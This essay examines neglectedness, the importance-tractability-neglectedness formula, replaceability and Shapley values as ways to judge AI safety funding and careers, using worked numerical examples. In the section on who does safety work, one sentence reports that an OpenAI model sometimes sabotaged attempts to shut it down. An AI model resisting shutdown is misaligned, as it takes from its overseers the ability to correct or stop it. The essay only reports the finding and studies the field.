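# Neglectedness and counterfactual impact as criteria for judging AI safety research and organisations

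## AI safety work, its funders, and why neglect became a reason to join

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially catastrophes as large as human extinction. Much of its early money and many of its early researchers came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and rough arithmetic to work out where money or a career does the most good. Before they fund or join a safety project, effective altruists tend to ask how many others already work on the problem (neglectedness) and what would have happened without the project (counterfactual impact). Both ideas came from comparing charities that had nothing to do with AI.

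### Effective altruism and the next dollar

Benjamin Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, describes how those comparisons went at 80,000 Hours, the career-advice nonprofit Todd founded with William MacAskill. They started with global health. Britain's National Health Service and many American government agencies will pay more than $1 million to save a life, while GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has found some that can save a child's life for about $3,000. When the gap is that wide, a donor's choice of problem can matter more than the size of the donation.

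80,000 Hours moved from global health to factory farming, and then to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Todd and colleagues were looking for big, solvable problems that few people worked on. Climate change did badly on this test. Todd thinks it is unlikely to end civilisation, and it already receives $6–10 billion a year from philanthropists, compared with about $1 billion for preventing pandemics.

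Todd prefers neglected problems because an extra person achieves the most there. Economists call the good that the next dollar or person does its marginal value, which can differ greatly from the average over all the dollars and people so far. Suppose a medical charity treats the cheapest cases first. It treated 1,000 patients with its first $100,000 and 400 with the next $100,000, and it would treat 100 with another $100,000. Its average so far is 7 patients per $1,000, but a new donation would pay for only 1 per $1,000. A smaller charity nearby treats 3 patients per $1,000 and could keep that up with another $100,000. A donor who compares averages would give $100,000 to the larger charity and help 100 people, though the same money would help 300 at the smaller one.

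An explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, makes the same point with an invented charity that researches rare diseases in puppies. The charity is rich enough to pay for the research without another gift, so the gift pays for an additional professional puppy cuddler instead.

Donors can almost never see what their own gift paid for in this way, but they can often find out how much money a cause already has. Since most managers pay for the important things first, a cause with little money probably still has important things to buy. So neglect is a stand-in for marginal value, which nobody can observe directly. Effective altruists treat it as one factor in a formula, along with a problem's importance and its tractability (how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve).

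### What safety work is, and who does it

80,000 Hours' 2025 profile *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* divides the work into technical research and governance. On the technical side, some researchers try to give models safer aims, most commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Others run evaluations, using test scenarios to find out what a model can do and what it tends to do. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to learn how it reaches decisions. Others build monitors, traps and shutdown mechanisms that should work even if a model's aims are bad.

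Governance researchers work on safety standards and audits, liability law, controls over computing power, and international agreements. Advocates press for such measures in public, and some want a pause in building larger models. Training programmes such as BlueDot Impact, which started in 2022, bring in newcomers. Technical research has long been the largest part of the field. In January 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* estimated that about three quarters of the people working directly to reduce the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe did technical research, with the rest split between governance research and advocacy. It also gave a very uncertain estimate that twice as many people worked in supporting roles as worked directly on the problem.

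The field of AI safety has no clear boundary. Engineers who make a system robust to odd or noisy inputs are doing safety work, but they are also improving the product. Including them can greatly change an estimate of the field's size, as the early counts showed.

Companies that train frontier AI models employ their own safety teams. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models partly by having a model revise its answers against a written list of principles and then learn from the revisions. Independent nonprofits often test the companies' models. Palisade Research, for example, found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down. Universities house research groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Governments have also set up institutes. The computer scientist David Krueger, whom Mattila interviews in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power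 Grab*, spent six months helping to establish the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute and left it in early 2024.

### Who pays for it

AI companies pay for their own safety teams, and philanthropists pay for much of the rest. By far the largest of these philanthropic funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who still provide most of its money. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it supports. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses from public information, estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects it to give about $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research rather than through applications. According to Research Connect's *Coefficient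 Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, Coefficient's AI fund supports technical research, governance work and "capacity building", which includes bringing people into the field.

Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mostly advises rich donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, by the bulletin's estimate, but may give $250 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, whose priorities include legal limits on AI development. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, focuses on academic research.

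Some funders support projects that are too small or too new for the large funders. The Long-Term Future Fund has made grants of $5,000 to $200,000, many of them to individuals. In 2026 its parent organisation announced a further fund for early-stage work. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* warns that most of the grants will yield little and that an occasional large success has to make up for the rest. AI companies also fund some outside work. AI developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the University of Toronto and the University of Illinois among the recipients.

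These funders often back the same organisations. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its backers included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If one of the three had stayed out, the others might have given more, or FAR.AI might have stayed smaller, and the size of the grants alone doesn't show which would have happened.

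### How neglect entered the case

Ten years ago hardly any of this money existed, and people who wanted others to join the field often said so. In 2016 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had drawn many people to the subject, described driving out of an ordinary city past hundreds of company buildings, one of which might house people designing a publicity campaign for a razor blade. He said that any one of those buildings had more resources than humanity was spending on AI safety. The next year Robert Wiblin estimated in 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe, while others spent billions making it more powerful.

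The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) was a more careful attempt, adding up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. In 2014 almost all the spending came from two groups, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which together spent $1.75 million. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some programme in the area and total spending had reached $6.56 million. Even then, Google DeepMind had the equivalent of only three or four full-time staff working on technical safety, and OpenAI had about one.

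The Centre forecast $10.5 million for 2017, which it called a very loose guess. In 2018, Seb Farquhar gave a total of $9.09 million. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million a year. NTI's *Risky Business* also records Ord's comparison for existential risks in general, that humanity spends less on securing its long-term potential than on ice cream.

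All the figures suggest a tiny field, but Wiblin counted people while the others counted money, and spending can be a poor guide to how much research is done. Several researchers had moved from nonprofits to DeepMind and OpenAI, and the Centre for Effective Altruism noted that such a move could raise a researcher's cost roughly tenfold without a matching rise in output. The totals also left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than AI safety.

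*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) addresses that omission. It cites the estimates of Bostrom, 80,000 Hours and Farquhar and argues that they were too low. Its author, then a PhD student, writes of being drawn to AI safety partly because numbers like these made it look like the best thing to work on. The essay roughly estimates that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. It counts only the share of their work that might bear on controlling very advanced systems, and treats each unit of that work as 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem. Even after these reductions, it finds that the academic contribution could be about as large as everything effective altruists were contributing.

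The model's author says not to trust its central estimates, which depend heavily on how much one discounts research by people who are trying to solve a different problem. One commenter thought the discount should be much steeper, because alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend) probably needs focused attention, and credited effective altruists with about 70% of the valuable work. The author did not think the correction should change anyone's priorities much, since even the larger field was very small next to the investment in making AI more capable. That seems right for 2020. Whether the field counted as neglected therefore depended both on its size and on whether it was compared with a razor-blade campaign, academic computer science or the AI industry.

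Neglect has remained part of the argument. The 2025 profile of power-seeking AI rests on five claims: people will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals; such systems may seek power; they could succeed in disempowering humanity; people may build them without enough safeguards anyway; and work on the problem is "tractable and neglected". By then 80,000 Hours estimated that a few thousand people worked on major AI risks, and compared them with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity. Bostrom had compared the whole field with a single office building, which held far more people. The gap in the later comparison is much smaller, but it still supports the claim of neglect.

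80,000 Hours put the point more strongly in February 2026. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by Zershaaneh Qureshi, calls AI risks "severely neglected" compared with many other world problems and concludes that each additional person can make a bigger difference. Qureshi also sees reason to expect the neglect to last, because the people with the most influence over AI have weak incentives to put safety first. AI companies want revenue and feel pressure to move fast, and politicians answer to public opinion and the next election.

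### The crowd and the alternative

Unlike the headcounts, the point about incentives is a prediction about what companies and politicians will do if nobody else steps in. A reader could accept every count above and still doubt it. The 2025 profile lists, among the objections to working on the problem, that developers may solve it by default while trying to make AI useful. If they do, an additional safety researcher may add little, even if few others work in the field.

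Neglectedness depends on who is working on a problem now and how much money they have. Other things equal, effective altruists treat a large number of people working on a problem as a reason to work on something else, because others have probably taken the most useful tasks already. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability* points out that many leftists instead see a movement's size as a reason to join it, since they think only a broad, coordinated effort can shift the balance of power.

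Counterfactual impact depends on what would happen if a person took another job or an organisation never opened. Nobody can measure this alternative directly, because it does not happen, and it includes the future as well as the present. Another commenter on the 2020 essay about academia expected people outside effective altruism to take up safety work, and explained that this was a claim about future work, not about who was doing it at the time.

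Suppose an engineer has an offer from one of the few teams that test models for some dangerous ability. The problem is neglected, but if the engineer declines and an equally good applicant accepts, the team will run much the same tests. Now suppose another engineer works on RLHF, which has many more researchers, and notices a flaw that none of them was going to look for. Without this engineer, the flaw would stay in the models.

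## Neglectedness: the formula and when it misleads

The formula that combines neglectedness with importance and tractability defines neglectedness exactly and shows under what conditions a small headcount is a reason to work on a problem.

### From checklist to formula

The formula began as a checklist for choosing political causes. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky described how GiveWell Labs, which later became Coefficient Giving, was picking American policies to work on. Karnofsky asked how much humanitarian benefit a policy victory would bring (importance), how likely a victory was (tractability), and how many advocates were already pushing for similar goals (crowdedness). Karnofsky didn't multiply the answers together, and thought they were good for little more than telling an enormously important area from a fairly unimportant one. The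 criteria also overlapped. A gap in existing efforts is one reason to hope that a newcomer will make progress, so crowdedness affects tractability. Crowdedness can also vary within a policy area, with many academics working on it but hardly any think tanks.

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, brought the checklist closer to arithmetic. Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled research problems whose difficulty nobody knows in advance and derived the expected benefit of each dollar spent on them. 80,000 Hours later published a quantitative version of the checklist. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* page (the letters stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness) credits its definitions to Cotton-Barratt:

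- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar or person

When someone multiplies the three, both percentages cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar or person.

Suppose that solving 1% of a disease saves 50 lives, that a 1% increase in spending solves 0.2% of it, and that current spending is $10 million a year. One more dollar raises spending by 0.00001%, so it saves 50 × 0.2 × 0.00001 = 0.0001 lives, or one life per $10,000. If current spending were $100 million a year and the other two figures were the same, saving a life would cost $100,000.

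80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* measures tractability as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) explains that this measure replaced a qualitative score. Because problems differ so much, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference. If a field's spending grows from $10 million to $1 billion a year, it loses four points for neglectedness, and the next dollar does a hundredth as much good, other things equal.

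The qualifier "other things equal" is important here. The formula holds for every problem by definition because the percentages always cancel. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) points out that the formula alone is therefore uninformative about future work. A donor can learn something from a headcount only by making a further assumption, usually that tractability stays about the same as the field grows.

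### Why a crowd lowers the value of the next person

If tractability stays the same, each 1% increase in resources solves the same share of the problem, however large the field is, so total progress grows with the logarithm of resources. Let R be the number of people in a field and k × ln R the total value of their work, where k is larger for problems that are more important or more tractable. The slope is k/R, so one more person adds about k/R.

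AI safety grew from 400 workers to 1,100 between two estimates that a later section examines. One more worker would have added k/400 at the start but adds k/1,100 at the end, or 36% as much. The 700 people who joined in between added, on average, about 58% as much as one more worker would have at the start. A donor who expected the next hire to add as much as the average recent one would therefore overrate that hire by about 60%.

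Even so, a crowded field may be the best place for the next hire. Suppose AI risk is ten times as important as some other problem and equally tractable. With A people on AI risk and B on the other problem, one more person adds 10k/A to the first or k/B to the second, where k is a constant. These are equal when A is ten times B, so an adviser who could place people freely would put ten times as many on AI risk. With 1,100 people on AI risk, the other problem should have 110. If it has 200, the next person does nearly twice as much good on AI risk, although that field is more than five times as crowded. If it has 50, the next person should work on the other problem. For this reason, 80,000 Hours tells readers to judge importance and neglectedness together.

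The case for using a logarithm comes mostly from how research fields have progressed. In a post on what he calls the law of logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt notes that American drug approvals have risen roughly linearly while the resources behind them rose exponentially, as a logarithmic relationship would produce. In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reported the same pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. The likely explanation is that the problems in a field differ enormously in difficulty and people do the easy, valuable ones first. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that drug approvals may have slowed for other reasons as well.

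He also expects the law to fail at the very start of a field, where returns may be higher, and at the very end, where they may be lower. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young ones. If progress follows the square root, growth from 400 to 1,100 workers reduces the value of an additional worker to 60% of its earlier level, rather than the 36% implied by the logarithm. AI safety may be young enough for 60% to be the closer estimate, though the number of eminent contributors is a doubtful measure of progress.

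### Fields that are too small

Some fields are so small that an extra dollar achieves almost nothing. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Saulius Šimčikas (2020) describes looking into animals that seemingly nobody was working to protect, such as baitfish and the rodents fed to pet snakes. Šimčikas noticed that a newcomer would have to do a lot of work before helping a single animal, although the neglect had at first looked like an advantage. No expert could teach the subject, a new organisation would employ only beginners, and donors would have to start caring about something they had never heard of.

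A comment under *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives a starker example. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have given an appreciable chance of solving the problem, but going from $1 million to $2 million would not, since $2 million can't pay to distribute doses to billions of people. Under a logarithmic model, the two doublings are equally valuable. Early money is sometimes more useful than its direct effects suggest because it attracts later money, but with COVID it was obvious that others would spend far more than $2 million whatever the first donor did.

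One suggestion in the replies to Šimčikas is to measure neglectedness for a contribution of a particular size. A donation of $1 million might cover a new cause's set-up costs when $1,000 would not, and splitting the million among twenty new causes might not get any of them started. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase at very small scales, but thinks this is more common within organisations than across whole problems.

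In some causes, returns may also keep increasing well after the start. Donny Feng gives the example of solar energy, where each investment lowers costs and speeds adoption, which makes further investment more useful. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) urges effective altruists to support mainstream social movements on similar grounds, because extra help can speed up a change that is already happening. If that is right, people who campaign for limits on AI have more reason to want many others working alongside them than people who study a model's internal workings do.

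Another of the 2020 replies put AI research itself at the bottom of the curve, because nobody was yet building anything like a dangerous AI and papers on the subject could only inform more papers. That worry was reasonable then, but it is weaker now that groups such as Palisade can run their tests on real models. The field as a whole also now has training programmes, funders and employers, though a new line of research within it may still need initial investment.

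### Estimating the returns directly

How much of a problem a further dollar will solve depends only partly on how many people already work on it. It also depends on political opposition, the incentives of the people whose behaviour has to change, and how many of them have to act together. Nuclear power is a much more neglected response to climate change than renewable energy, but it is arguably also more unpopular, whatever its level of funding.

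Some critics therefore want to define tractability as the share of a problem that an extra dollar solves, and to treat neglectedness as one input to that estimate. Importance times tractability then gives the marginal value, so a donor who knows both doesn't need a separate neglectedness score.

Hardly any donors have a useful intuition about what share of the AI safety problem another $1,000 would solve. It is a little easier to picture what would happen if the whole field doubled in size. The critics rightly reply that answering either question involves the same guess about how much work the whole problem requires, but to answer the second, donors at least have to find out how big the field is. When the returns are too hard to estimate, the critics themselves start with a ranking by importance and current resources, then ask whether opposition, incentives and other factors are bad enough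 to overturn it.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives a reason to think they often won't be. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same progress. Most problems that people could solve are probably easier than that. If a problem were ten times more tractable than the typical one, a single doubling would solve it completely. So tractability should vary by a factor of about 100, whereas 80,000 Hours' scales allow importance to vary by a factor of 100 million and neglectedness by a million. The argument assumes logarithmic returns and some plan of attack, which problems like teleportation lack. People dispute whether AI risk has such a plan. One commenter quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as saying it saw no promising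 angle on the core problem.

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on 80,000 Hours' framework, objects to assuming any standard curve for returns. For some problems, almost all the value comes at the end. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, and an AI system that is nearly safe might still be a disaster. If such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, early and late hours are worth the same, and it doesn't matter how many people already work on it. For other problems, the essay suggests comparing progress with spending at several points in a field's history and fitting a curve to the results, but it doesn't attempt this and acknowledges that it would be hard.

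The point about vaccines is correct when people know how much work remains, but they usually don't. Suppose a problem might take anywhere from 1 to 1,024 person-years to solve, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any of the ten doublings in that range. Each doubling then has a 10% chance of finishing the job, but the first takes one person-year and the last takes 512. Until people know how much work is needed, expected returns are therefore logarithmic, even though all the value will come at once.

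The essay is more convincing when it argues that a few individuals doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, and that someone exceptional in one field may be ordinary in another. That difference can easily matter more than how crowded a field is. 80,000 Hours replied that its framework already lets personal fit change a comparison by up to 100 times. If fit matters that much, someone choosing between two fields may learn more from assessing their own abilities honestly than from comparing how many people work in each.

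One of the replies suggests combining money and people into a single total, the square root of money times people, so that new funding makes each additional person more productive. If value is the logarithm of this total, the gain in productivity is exactly offset because adding to a larger total is worth less. The value of one more person therefore depends only on how many people there already are. On this model, a surge of philanthropic money into AI safety would not by itself make another researcher less useful.

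*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) proposes a replacement for neglectedness that doesn't assume diminishing returns. If every worker clearing a pile of rubbish from a garden removes the same amount, however many came before, the pile becomes less neglected as workers arrive and, by the definitions above, more tractable. The product of neglectedness and tractability stays correct, but neither factor means much by itself.

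MacAskill and colleagues instead start from the average share of the problem that a unit of work would solve, counting all the work needed for a full solution. They divide the progress from the next unit by this average and call the result leverage. If a problem needs 10,000 years of work, the average year solves 0.01% of it. If another year now would solve 0.05%, leverage is 5, and easy work remains. If it would solve 0.002%, leverage is 0.2, perhaps because others have already done the easy parts or because nobody has done the set-up work yet. In the rubbish example, leverage is always 1 because every unit of work solves the same share.

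Leverage better describes what a donor wants to know, but it is much harder to estimate because it depends on both the total work a problem needs and what the next year of work would achieve. Nobody knows how much work it would take to make advanced AI safe, but people can at least try to count the researchers working on it.

### Why other people stayed away

A field may also be small because informed people looked at it and decided against it. If all other donors shared a newcomer's values, knew the facts, and gave wherever the next dollar did the most good, they would move money until the last dollar did equal good in every cause they supported. One cause might end up with $90 million and another with $10 million, and the newcomer would do equally well by giving to either. Causes with no money would be worse than both, because the other donors would have rejected them on the merits.

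Real donors are less well informed than that and disagree about what matters, so neglect is still some evidence of a missed opportunity. The evidence is weaker where other donors are careful and share the same goals. One commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* had assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause and given up on it because there was no organisation to fund. Neglect can also reflect how hard a problem looks. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health by 80,000 Hours' figures, but very few institutes work on its causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is too hard.

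80,000 Hours agrees that neglect is a good sign only when others stay away for bad reasons. The most common bad reason may be that they don't value the result. 80,000 Hours cites an argument that someone who cares about an issue ten times as much as the average person should expect to do ten times as much good, by their own standards, when working on it. It thinks society greatly undervalues future generations, so it expects to find good opportunities to help them that others have passed over.

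Qureshi gave the weak incentives of AI companies and politicians as a reason to expect lasting neglect. They are a bad reason of this kind, because they have no bearing on whether safety research works. A machine-learning researcher who spent two years on alignment and left because nothing was working would be evidence of a good reason for the neglect. A headcount doesn't distinguish that researcher from someone who never heard of the problem, so anyone relying on one should talk to a few people who left.

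### How wide to draw the field

The formula can give a badly distorted answer if the field is defined carelessly. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a post about back-of-the-envelope calculations with the formula, warns against defining a problem broadly when measuring its importance but narrowly when counting the resources already spent on it. For example, an analyst might value "improving institutional decision-making" by imagining that the world's key institutions became saner, but then count only the few people who use that phrase for their work. This leaves out everyone else who already helps those institutions think more clearly.

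People who contrast the billions spent on AI with the few people working on AI safety can make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 specialists work on AI safety, and the useful part of everyone else's work on reliable systems is equivalent to another 4,000. With logarithmic returns, the next person adds k/5,000. An analyst who counts only the specialists gets k/1,000, which is five times too high.

80,000 Hours also usually counts only direct work, but it adjusts for this in its tractability estimate. In the example, doubling the specialists raises the real total only from 5,000 to 6,000, so it solves much less of the problem than doubling the total would. Counting only the specialists therefore leads to an error if the analyst assumes a typical tractability, such as 10% per doubling, instead of a lower one that reflects this smaller increase.

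Defining a problem more widely can also make a project look better without changing it. Suppose a plan to vaccinate 100 people is judged against a problem redefined to include 100,000 more who live in a war zone and are extremely hard to reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold, and neglectedness hardly changes. An analyst who assumes that tractability varies by at most 100 times will cut it by no more than that. The plan now looks ten times better, although the next dollar buys the same vaccines for the same people. *ITN 201* describes the same danger in causes such as "preparing for the intelligence explosion", a period in which AI would rapidly improve itself. If success includes an ideal division of the resources of outer space, the stakes are vast, but it is far from clear that anyone today can affect that division.

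Defining a problem very narrowly can also make the score misleading. Donors spend a great deal on poverty but nothing on one particular poor person who has never received aid. If helping that person counts as a separate problem, its neglectedness score is infinite, even if helping them costs the same as helping anyone else.

The formula therefore works better for choosing which causes to look into than for choosing between projects. Donors pay for a particular study or campaign, which can be good even in a crowded cause or bad even in a neglected one. Once a donor has a proposal with a budget and a plan, it makes more sense to estimate what the money would do.

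In March 2025 this led to an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. *tlevin's Quick takes* proposed dropping neglectedness and ranking causes by importance times tractability alone. It pointed out that Coefficient had a programme for scientific research, on which the world spends over $2 trillion. It also cited American politics, another field that people often call crowded, where effective altruists had started or funded polling and message-testing that did better than the established organisations. Michael Dickens replied that neglect was still a strong guide and that every good project he could think of was neglected. He thought "scientific research" was far too broad a category, and that using it was like saying shrimp welfare isn't neglected because animal shelters get money.

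Dickens added that if the polling was about AI safety, it was highly neglected because nobody had been doing it before. tlevin agreed about that case but had meant ordinary campaign polling, where there were many incumbents who, in tlevin's view, were not very good. Both wanted donors to find valuable work that others had missed, but they disagreed about whether the size of the surrounding field helps in finding it. American politics is a fair example of how little it can help, because a donor who dismissed the whole field as crowded would never have looked at its polling.

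Another participant defended neglectedness by imagining that many think tanks had been planning polls on AI safety and many funders had been eager to pay for them. Effective altruists' money would then have achieved little, because the polls would have happened without it. That is a good reason not to pay for a poll, but it concerns replaceability, the subject of the next section. A count of existing AI safety polls would still have been zero if the think tanks had not started yet.

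## Counterfactual impact: what would have happened otherwise

An action's counterfactual impact is the value of the world with that action minus the value it would have had without it. Suppose a donor pays for an AI safety poll worth 100, and a think tank would otherwise have run one worth 90. Paying for the poll has a counterfactual impact of 10, plus the value of whatever the think tank does with the money it saves.

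The donor usually can't be sure what the think tank would have done, so must weight each possibility by its probability. If the think tank had a 60% chance of running its poll, the donor's expected impact is 100 − 0.6 × 90 = 46, leaving the savings aside. The donor may find out later that the think tank had already hired interviewers and that the actual impact was 10. Paying could still have been the right decision given what the donor knew at the time.

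*Shapley values* (Nuño Sempere, 2019) defines a person's impact as the value of the world minus its value without that person. Someone choosing between two jobs needs to compare the actions instead, because they will do something useful either way. If an engineer would add 50 units of value in one job and 40 in the other, taking the first has a counterfactual impact of 10, although a world without the engineer would be worse by 50.

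### Jobs and grants

80,000 Hours used to explain replaceability with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had turned down the job, another would probably have taken it and saved most of the same patients, so the first surgeon's counterfactual impact is less than 100 lives. Some readers went further and concluded that they would achieve almost nothing in any job that other people wanted.

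In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours apologised for encouraging that conclusion. An employer that loses its first choice may hire nobody, or may hire a runner-up who is much worse at the job. If the first choice takes the job, the runner-up can do good somewhere else.

All of these can matter in a single decision. Suppose a safety team's preferred candidate would do work worth 100. Without that person, the team has a 70% chance of hiring a runner-up worth 80 and a 30% chance of leaving the post empty, so the expected value of the work is 56. The preferred candidate therefore adds 44 to the team. In the 70% of cases where the team would have hired the runner-up, the runner-up is now free to add 30 at another organisation, which adds an expected 21 and brings the total to 65. If the preferred candidate would have added 40 in their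 own next-best job, taking this one has a counterfactual impact of 25.

Most applicants can't fill in these numbers, but 80,000 Hours recommends that they ask the employer what it would do if they turned the job down. It also treats a good fit for the job as evidence that a person is hard to replace.

80,000 Hours is just as wary of people who excuse a harmful job by saying that someone else would do it. If half the harm would have happened anyway, the other half may still be a lot. Many moral theories also forbid harming someone even if another person is about to harm them. For example, it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman would shoot him a moment later.

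Donations can be harder to replace than work, since very few people give away 30% or more of their income. But another funder may have been ready to pay for the same project. Sempere gives the example of the Against Malaria Foundation spending $1 million on bed nets. If it had spent nothing, Britain's aid department would have spent $500,000 on the same nets. Instead, the department spends that money on something half as valuable. The foundation's counterfactual impact is therefore equivalent to $750,000 of spending on nets ($1 million − $500,000 + $250,000).

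That is a case of crowding out, but one funder can also draw in another. Suppose the foundation's commitment persuades the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as good. The counterfactual impact of the same $1 million is then $1.2 million, 60% higher than in the first case, because the other funder responds differently.

Two groups can do nearly identical work without either replacing the other. Nick Laing, replying to an essay by David Manheim, gives the example of two charities that both hand out bed nets, one funded by the American government and the other by the British. If neither could have raised the other's money, together they distribute twice as many nets as either would alone. A donor who sees two AI safety groups running similar tests still needs to find out whether the second group's staff and money would otherwise have gone to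 the first.

### Research that would have come later

If a researcher doesn't make a discovery, someone else often makes it later. Cotton-Barratt therefore values most research by how much sooner the world gets the result. Suppose a safety technique lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points in each year of use, and a team finds it six months before anyone else would have. The team's counterfactual impact is 0.05 percentage points. If nobody else would have found it for 20 years, the impact would be about 2 points, or forty times as much.

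The importance of a discovery is a poor guide to what the discoverer added. Carl Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley did so independently in 1774. *distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* argues that the discovery mattered enormously but that Scheele added relatively little, because Priestley was close behind. *Leading The Parade* compares people in this position to someone walking just ahead of a marching band. If that person turned down a side street, the band would be briefly confused and then continue along its route.

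Some discoverers had no close rival. A 2024 forum discussion, *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, collects possible examples. One participant suggests penicillin, because people had noticed the antibiotic effects of mould 30 years earlier and nobody had investigated it as a medicine. The participant also suggests Louis Pasteur's work on germs, which came two centuries after the microscope. Such a long delay is decent evidence that nobody else was about to make the discovery, but it is only available in hindsight. A researcher choosing a project can at best ask who else is working on it and how far they have got.

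Cotton-Barratt also estimates how much sooner a donation brings a solution. Suppose a problem takes some fixed but unknown amount of work, and the field will be spending $500 million a year when the problem is solved. An extra $1 million now lets the field finish that work 1/500 of a year earlier, or about 18 hours. Other funders also save the last $1 million they would have spent and can use it for something else.

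Reaching a solution eighteen hours sooner may be worth a great deal if the solution is valuable enough. Cotton-Barratt's example is nuclear fusion, with annual spending of $5 billion and a benefit of $1,000 billion for each year that success comes sooner. If there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's, an extra dollar of research produces roughly $22 of benefit. That dollar would produce half as much if annual spending were twice as high, so the size of the field matters here too.

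The estimate assumes that other funders don't respond to the extra dollar. Cotton-Barratt expects this to hold in the very short term, but early work can later attract money by showing that a field is promising, or drive it away by using up the best opportunities. He also assumes that a solution keeps producing benefits year after year. This doesn't hold for someone breaking a cipher to read a single urgent message, because a late solution may be worthless.

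Some AI safety research, such as a better way of testing models, is useful every year, but other research may matter only if it is finished in time. If a company needs a particular test before it releases a dangerous system, a result that comes a month after the release may be too late to prevent the harm. A team that produced the result six months earlier could deserve credit for its full value.

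### When the credits don't add up

Suppose a researcher has an idea that needs $1 million, and only one funder will pay for it. The finished work is worth 100. It would not exist if either of them had stayed out, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100. Their impacts add up to 200, twice the value of the work.

Suppose two teams finish the same work at the same time. If either had stayed out, the other would still have produced everything, so each team has a counterfactual impact of zero, although together they produced 100. Sempere's example is calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the world would still have had calculus from the other.

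These figures don't contradict each other. Each one measures what would have changed if one party had acted differently, allowing for how everyone else would have responded. The counterfactual impact of Newton and Leibniz together is the whole of calculus, because neither would have been there to develop it in the other's place. The figures mislead only when someone adds them up. If the researcher's employer and the funder both report the finished work as their own achievement, a reader who totals the two reports will count it twice.

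Double counting also distorts cost estimates. Sempere imagines that saving a life requires a charity to hand out nets, a researcher to evaluate the charity, a writer to publicise it and a donor to fund it. If each spends $5,000, each can correctly say that the life depended on their $5,000. But saving another life by repeating all four steps would cost $20,000. The $5,000 figure is right only for a donor who gives after the others have spent their money, or whose gift doesn't require them to spend more.

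### The Shapley value

Sempere wants a measure of impact in which the parties' shares always add up to the total, and proposes the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins a project, taken over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time.

Suppose a researcher and a funder can together produce safety work worth 100, and neither can produce anything alone. An AI company could produce a version worth 80 without them. If all three take part, the total is still 100. The order in which they join changes what each one adds:

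| Order of joining | Researcher adds | Funder adds | Company adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, funder, company | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Researcher, company, funder | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Funder, researcher, company | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Funder, company, researcher | 20 | 0 | 80 |
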